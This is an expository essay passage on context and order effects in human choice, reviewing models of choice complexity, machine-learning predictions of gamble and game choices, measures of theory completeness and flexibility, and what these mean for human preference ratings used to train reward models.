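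### When order makes the judge's work easier

So far, context has added to the rule, but it can also save effort for someone who reads options one at a time. A 1981 American Airlines study found that travel agents booked the flight at the top of the screen 53% of the time. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) uses this case to introduce a model of choosing from a list.

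The model is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads the options in order. After each one, it either stops and chooses or moves to a state that serves as its memory of what it has read. Salant measures the complexity of a rule by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

A person who takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory, needs only one state. Choosing the best of n possible options takes n − 1 states. Suppose two options would leave her in the same state if they came first. If the next and last option is worse than both, she should go back to the first, but she no longer knows which one it was. The best possible option is the only one she doesn't need to remember, because she can stop as soon as she sees it.

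Salant proved that any rule needing fewer states than choosing the best option has order effects, meaning that for some set of options, the choice depends on which comes first. Rules that ignore order but still violate rationality, such as the frog's legs rule or always taking a compromise, need more states than choosing the best. By this measure, order effects can make a choice rule simpler, while a decoy effect that is the same in every order makes it more complex.

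There is some evidence that people economise on states. In an experiment in *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023), people used rules simpler than the optimal one. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the optimal rule, even though it was as complex as the task allowed.

Salant's theorem does not carry over directly to ratings. A rater who scores each essay against a fixed standard as she reads it needs only one state, because her score depends only on the essay in front of her. If she marks an essay down because the previous one was good, she has to remember something about the previous one, which takes at least two states. So for scores on a fixed standard, the rule without context is the simplest, and order effects add complexity.

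The theorem is more relevant when the task is comparative. A labeller who must pick the best of several long responses has to remember the leading one while reading the rest, and may settle for the first good answer to avoid this. She has less to remember if all the responses stay on the screen. A rater with no fixed standard is an intermediate case. Scoring each essay by its exact rank among those read so far, as in Wang and Pananjady's rule, takes a lot of memory. Comparing it only with the last essay or two takes much less, but makes the scores depend more on the order.

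A rule that is simple to carry out can also be simple to learn. With ten options, there are 1,024 ways to divide them into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. If the data record the order of the list, the same calculation as before shows that 95 examples are enough to learn which division a person uses, compared with 172 for a ranking. So a judge who violates a rule of rational choice can be easier to learn than one who obeys it, and we can't tell from the violation alone how complex her judgment is.

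## How simple are the models that best predict context-dependent choices?

The number of examples a learner needs depends on the kind of rule people follow, which researchers can infer only from people's choices. They can look for it by fitting a series of models, each able to use more of the context than the last, and checking which best predicts new choices.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) studied how people choose between two gambles, each described by its payoffs and their probabilities. Participants received a bonus that depended on one of their choices. The dataset covers 9,831 different pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset.

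The simplest models in the series value each gamble separately:

value of a gamble = Σ u(payoff) × π(probability)

Expected utility theory lets u be any curve, so that a second $100 can be worth less than the first, but uses the stated probabilities unchanged. Prospect theory also lets π distort the probabilities, so that people might treat a 5% chance as if it were 10%. Peterson and colleagues had neural networks learn whatever curves best fitted the choices, instead of assuming formulas for them, then tested the networks on about 1,000 pairs not used in training.

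A more flexible network could use any function to value a gamble, but it still valued each gamble separately. The most flexible network took both gambles as input together, so each could affect the value it gave the other. The table shows how often each of four models predicted which gamble most people chose.

| Model | What it can represent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One curve for money | 81.4% |
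| Prospect theory | One curve for money and one for probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture | Two curves of each kind, blended differently for each pair | 84.2% |
| Context-dependent network | Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |

Prediction error fell most when the network could take both gambles as input together. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), a commentary on the study, concludes that the key problem with popular models of choice is that they assume people evaluate each option in isolation. "Context" here means only the other gamble. The models received no information about a problem's wording or the problems that came before it.

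### Why one score per gamble is not enough

The models that value gambles separately turn those values into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, as a standard reward model does. The following gambles show what such a model cannot represent:

- A pays $15 or $20, with equal chances.
- B pays $13 or $14, with equal chances.
- C pays $50 with a 27% chance and otherwise nothing.

Suppose people split evenly between B and C. A model with one score per gamble must then give B and C the same score, so it predicts that the same share of people would choose A over B as would choose A over C. But nearly everyone would choose A over B, because A's worst payoff beats B's best, while some people would pass up A for a chance at C's $50. Pairs like A and B were among those where the network most outperformed the simpler models.

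Differences between people could produce the same pattern, as they could with the fish and steak eaters, but they are unlikely to account for the whole effect. Peterson and colleagues found similar results when they tested the models on individual participants in a second dataset of 1,000 problems. When they adjusted the mixture model to each person, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory.

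### Four curves and a way to blend them

To find out what the large network had learned, Peterson and colleagues gave simpler models selected pieces of context. Predictions barely improved when the value of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved a great deal when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Adding the probabilities improved them only slightly further.

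The mixture model uses two curves for money and two for probability. One money curve treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small chances. For each pair of gambles, the model blends the two money curves and the two probability curves in proportions that depend on both gambles. When every payoff of one gamble is higher than every payoff of the other, the model doesn't use the curves and predicts that a fixed percentage of people will choose the worse gamble.

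The mixture captured nearly three quarters of the network's improvement in accuracy over prospect theory. Its squared error was slightly lower than the network's, and it needed less data.

This supports both sides of the argument about complexity. People's choices depend on the rival gamble in ways that 21 other well-known theories did not capture, since none of them beat prospect theory. Yet four simple curves and a way of blending them capture most of that dependence. It is less certain that the blending is simple, because two neural networks set the proportions. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied best predicted which money curve the model used, which suggests that a short rule could replace much of what those networks do.

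Which model predicts best also depends on the amount of data. The learned curve for money needed about a quarter of the dataset, or roughly 2,500 pairs, to predict choices better than the formulas that theorists had proposed. With only as much data as earlier experiments had collected, the theorists' models predicted better than the networks. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simple. Small datasets may also have kept the linear models of expert judges simple, because in most studies researchers fitted them to at most a few hundred cases per judge.

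### How much is there left to predict?

An accuracy of 84.8% could be close to the best possible or far from it. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure that takes the limit into account:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. A lookup table estimates the lowest possible error by predicting, for each item, the average answer that other people gave. This works only when many people have judged each item.

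The first example uses 8,906 answers from 179 Swiss students, who said what certain payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The squared error was 103.8 when predicting each lottery's average payout, 67.4 for prospect theory with four parameters, and 65.6 for the lookup table of 50 separate averages. Prospect theory therefore achieved 36.4 of the lookup table's 38.2-point reduction in error, a completeness of 95%, while a simple version of expected utility reached only 11%. Most of the remaining error arose because different students gave different answers about the same lottery, which no model given only the lottery can predict.

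Theories of how people imitate randomness did much worse. Fudenberg and colleagues used 21,975 strings of eight coin flips that people had invented while trying to mimic a fair coin, and predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Always guessing 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. The better of two published theories, in which each flip tends to reverse the recent ones, reduced the error to 0.2492, while the lookup table reduced it to 0.2441, so the theory was only 14% complete. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, had reported similar figures from the same data, including 15% completeness for telling the human strings from truly random ones.

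Completeness was low here because of shortcomings in the theories, not because the behaviour is complex. Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted decision trees, which sort strings by yes-or-no questions about features such as the number of heads or the longest run. A tree with only two questions was 38% complete at predicting the last flip and 53% complete at spotting human strings. A tree with five was about 64% complete at both. In the later analysis, a table with eight entries, one for each possible number of heads, was 59% complete at predicting the last flip.

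Coin-flip strings resemble sequential effects in ratings because each answer depends on the ones before it. Kleinberg and colleagues also predicted baseball umpires' calls from their previous calls, and the same theory again captured only a small part of the predictable variation. Some of that variation may come from the pitches rather than the umpires, since successive pitches are not independent.

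### What completeness leaves out

Completeness depends on which inputs the model uses. As Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, if people value the same lottery differently when it is presented differently, no model based on the lottery alone can predict their answers perfectly. The lookup table averages over the presentations, so the differences count as unavoidable error. A model can therefore be 95% complete and still miss a large framing effect.

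A model's completeness also depends on the items it is tested on. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, a one-parameter model of how people play unfamiliar games was 67–68% complete on two sets of games, but 97% complete on games where one option was much better than the rest against an opponent who plays at random. High completeness on easy comparisons would therefore be weak evidence of high completeness on close ones.

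According to Liang, economic models predict what people say a simple lottery is worth almost as well as possible, but fall far short of machine learning at predicting choices between lotteries. We would expect this if the other option matters, since someone valuing a single lottery has no other option to compare it with. But the datasets also differ in other ways. The lotteries in the Swiss data had only two possible payoffs, while Peterson and colleagues sampled a far wider range of problems.

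### When the noise depends on the item

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured completeness for 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. In each game, two players each chose one of two options without knowing the other's choice, and a table showed what each player would receive for every combination of choices. The paper treated a neural network's error as the lowest possible error, so its completeness figures are too high if a lower error is possible.

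The standard prediction of game theory, in which players anticipate each other correctly and respond perfectly, was only 22% complete. A model with less demanding assumptions reached 82%. It assumes that people dislike risk, expect the other player to choose at random, and follow the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−η(value of A − value of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added number, η, that sets how precisely people respond to a difference in value. With a difference of 1, people choose the better option 88% of the time if η is 2, but 62% of the time if η is 0.5.

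Zhu and colleagues then let a network set, for each game, both η and people's beliefs about how precisely the other player responds. They also assumed two steps of reasoning about that player instead of one. These changes raised completeness to 96%. Letting the number of steps vary between games as well raised it only to 97%.

Much of what the 82% model missed was therefore a difference in precision between easy and hard games. The researchers summarised this difference in an index based on a few features of each game, such as how many reasoning steps it requires and how hard its trade-offs are. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain when the index was higher, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). The model that reached 96% also used neural networks rather than this short index.

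Zhu and colleagues call their best models context-dependent, using "context" to mean the table of payoffs, which is the item itself. Their study provides evidence about the complexity of the rule that maps an item to a choice. It does not test the effect of order, wording or an added option.

The result still matters for preference labelling because a standard reward model has no separate term for precision, so it must represent a difficult comparison as a small difference in quality. If people choose the better of two long proofs only 62% of the time because the proofs are hard to follow, the model will treat the proofs as nearly equal in quality.

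### Models that can fit almost anything

A high completeness score is less impressive if the model would also have fitted very different data. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) test for this by generating random answers that obey only basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fit the model to each random dataset and divide its error by the naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern the basic rules allow, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the naive rule.

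They tested versions of prospect theory on the 25 lotteries in the Swiss data that offered gains:

| Adjustable parts | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter for money | 18% | 0.81 |
| One for money, one for probability | 84% | 0.43 |
| Two for probability | 91% | 0.49 |
| One for money, two for probability | 95% | 0.29 |

The full version removed 95% of the naive error on real data, but it also removed 71% on random data, so its success on real data is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. The two-parameter version that used both parameters for probability fitted the real data better than the other two-parameter version and fitted random data worse, a difference that counting parameters would not have revealed.

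Description length combines fit and flexibility in a single number. The idea is to treat a model as a way of compressing data: a good model makes the answers short to write down, but a flexible model pays a penalty because it could have described many other answers equally well. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, uses the formula

description length = −ln(highest probability the model can give the actual data) + complexity

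where

complexity = ln(sum, over all possible datasets, of the highest probability the model can give each)

For a dataset with a single yes-or-no answer, a model that always predicts 50% gives each possible answer a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1 is 0, so the model has no complexity. A model that can choose any probability after seeing the answer gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer occurred. The sum over the two possible answers is then 2, and the complexity is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

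Cueva compares two theories of how people value lotteries, each with two adjustable parameters. In expected utility theory, one parameter represents a person's existing wealth and the other how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Both mainly change how cautious the person is, so they partly duplicate each other. The other theory takes money at face value and uses its two parameters to shape a curve for how people weigh probabilities. One changes how sharply the curve bends and the other how high it lies, which allows a wider range of behaviour. For a set of 50 lotteries, the first model has a complexity of 1.88 and the second 5.12, which means that they can produce roughly 7 (e^1.88) and 167 (e^5.12) distinguishable patterns of answers.

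Ignoring this difference can lead to choosing the wrong model. Cueva simulated 10,000 noisy datasets from each theory. When expected utility had produced the data, two standard criteria that penalise models only for their number of parameters chose it 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which compares errors on held-out data, chose it 68% of the time, and description length 99%. When the more flexible theory had produced the data, every method chose it about 99% of the time.

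Peterson et al. and Zhu et al. compared their models by error on held-out data. They found that models with a few interpretable parts can predict about as well as an unrestricted network, but held-out error does not measure how long a description the networks inside those models would need. Cueva compared description lengths for the Swiss lottery data and found that simple models of probability weighting did better than fuller versions of prospect theory.

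Flexible models can also do worse on unfamiliar items. Liang describes research in which machine-learning algorithms predicted risky choices better than economic models did when the training and test data came from the same source, but worse when the sources differed. The economic models predicted better when the test involved new lotteries. A similar problem arises whenever a reward model scores responses unlike those that people labelled.

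### Do language models reproduce the effects?

Language models learn from human writing, and developers often train them further on human ratings. If context effects are easy to learn from such data, the models might show these effects too.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested several language models, all long superseded, in *Instructed to Bias*. The models chose between phones, cars, frying pans and properties, each with a price and a quality rating, as in the original decoy experiments. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose the target when a decoy was present. An attraction effect should make the model choose the target more often whether the target is the cheaper or the more expensive product.

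None of the models clearly showed the human decoy effect. With a decoy, Mistral-Instruct chose the target 24 percentage points more often when the target was the more expensive product, but 3 points less often when it was the cheaper one. For Flan-T5, the changes were −18 and +20 points. It apparently chose the cheaper product more often whichever decoy appeared. This is a context effect, but not the one found in humans. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions introduces or strengthens human-like biases, but their evidence is much more consistent for two other biases than for the decoy effect.

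Peng, Gui and colleagues did a larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented. Other models from 2025 did no better overall, and neither did a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on the original answers.

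The twins did not reproduce the attraction and compromise effects. Peng and colleagues see this as part of a wider tendency for the twins to be too rational and too well informed. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. The researchers think the models had probably learned the classic result from published descriptions.

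A model's success on a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence that it has learned how context affects people. Success with new items and contexts would be better evidence, because it would show that the effect follows a pattern the model can extend. But we still couldn't tell much about how many examples it takes to learn the pattern, since the model has already read far more text than any person.

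A model's failure to reproduce an effect is just as hard to interpret. The effect could be too complicated to learn, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Developers reward models for correct and consistent answers, which makes the models less likely to reproduce human inconsistencies. Training data seldom include what else people saw when they made a choice. Attraction effects are also often weak or absent in people when the options are more realistic than pairs of numbers.

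The network in Peterson and colleagues' study had a much easier task, because it trained on thousands of human choices and its input included the rival gamble. It learned enough about the rival's influence to improve its predictions. A comparable test for raters would be to train a model on their verdicts and the recorded context, then measure how its accuracy on new items grows with the number of examples.

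### What would a completeness estimate for ratings require?

The completeness estimates that Liang reviews come from lotteries, games and similar economic decisions. None concerns ratings of text, and no one appears to have published an estimate for ratings of AI outputs. Such an estimate is difficult partly because the lookup table needs many verdicts on each item, while preference datasets usually contain only a few verdicts on each response.

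A purpose-built experiment could provide them. Suppose 30 people rate each of 200 responses in each of four contexts, such as after a good response, after a poor one, with an AI suggestion and without one. That would take 24,000 ratings. Researchers could then compare three predictions for a new rating:

- the average rating of that response across all contexts
- the same average plus a fixed adjustment for the context
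- the average rating of that response in that particular context

The improvement from the first prediction to the second would measure shifts, and that from the second to the third would measure interactions. For example, if the responses' true values have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and context raises or lowers them all by half a point, the predictable variance is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. A perfect model of the responses that left out context would be 90% complete, and one added parameter would account for the other 10%. If the third prediction were much better than the second, the model would need to learn how context affects different kinds of response. The experiment could miss small interactions, because with noise of 1.5 points per rating, an average of 30 ratings is typically off by about 0.3 points.
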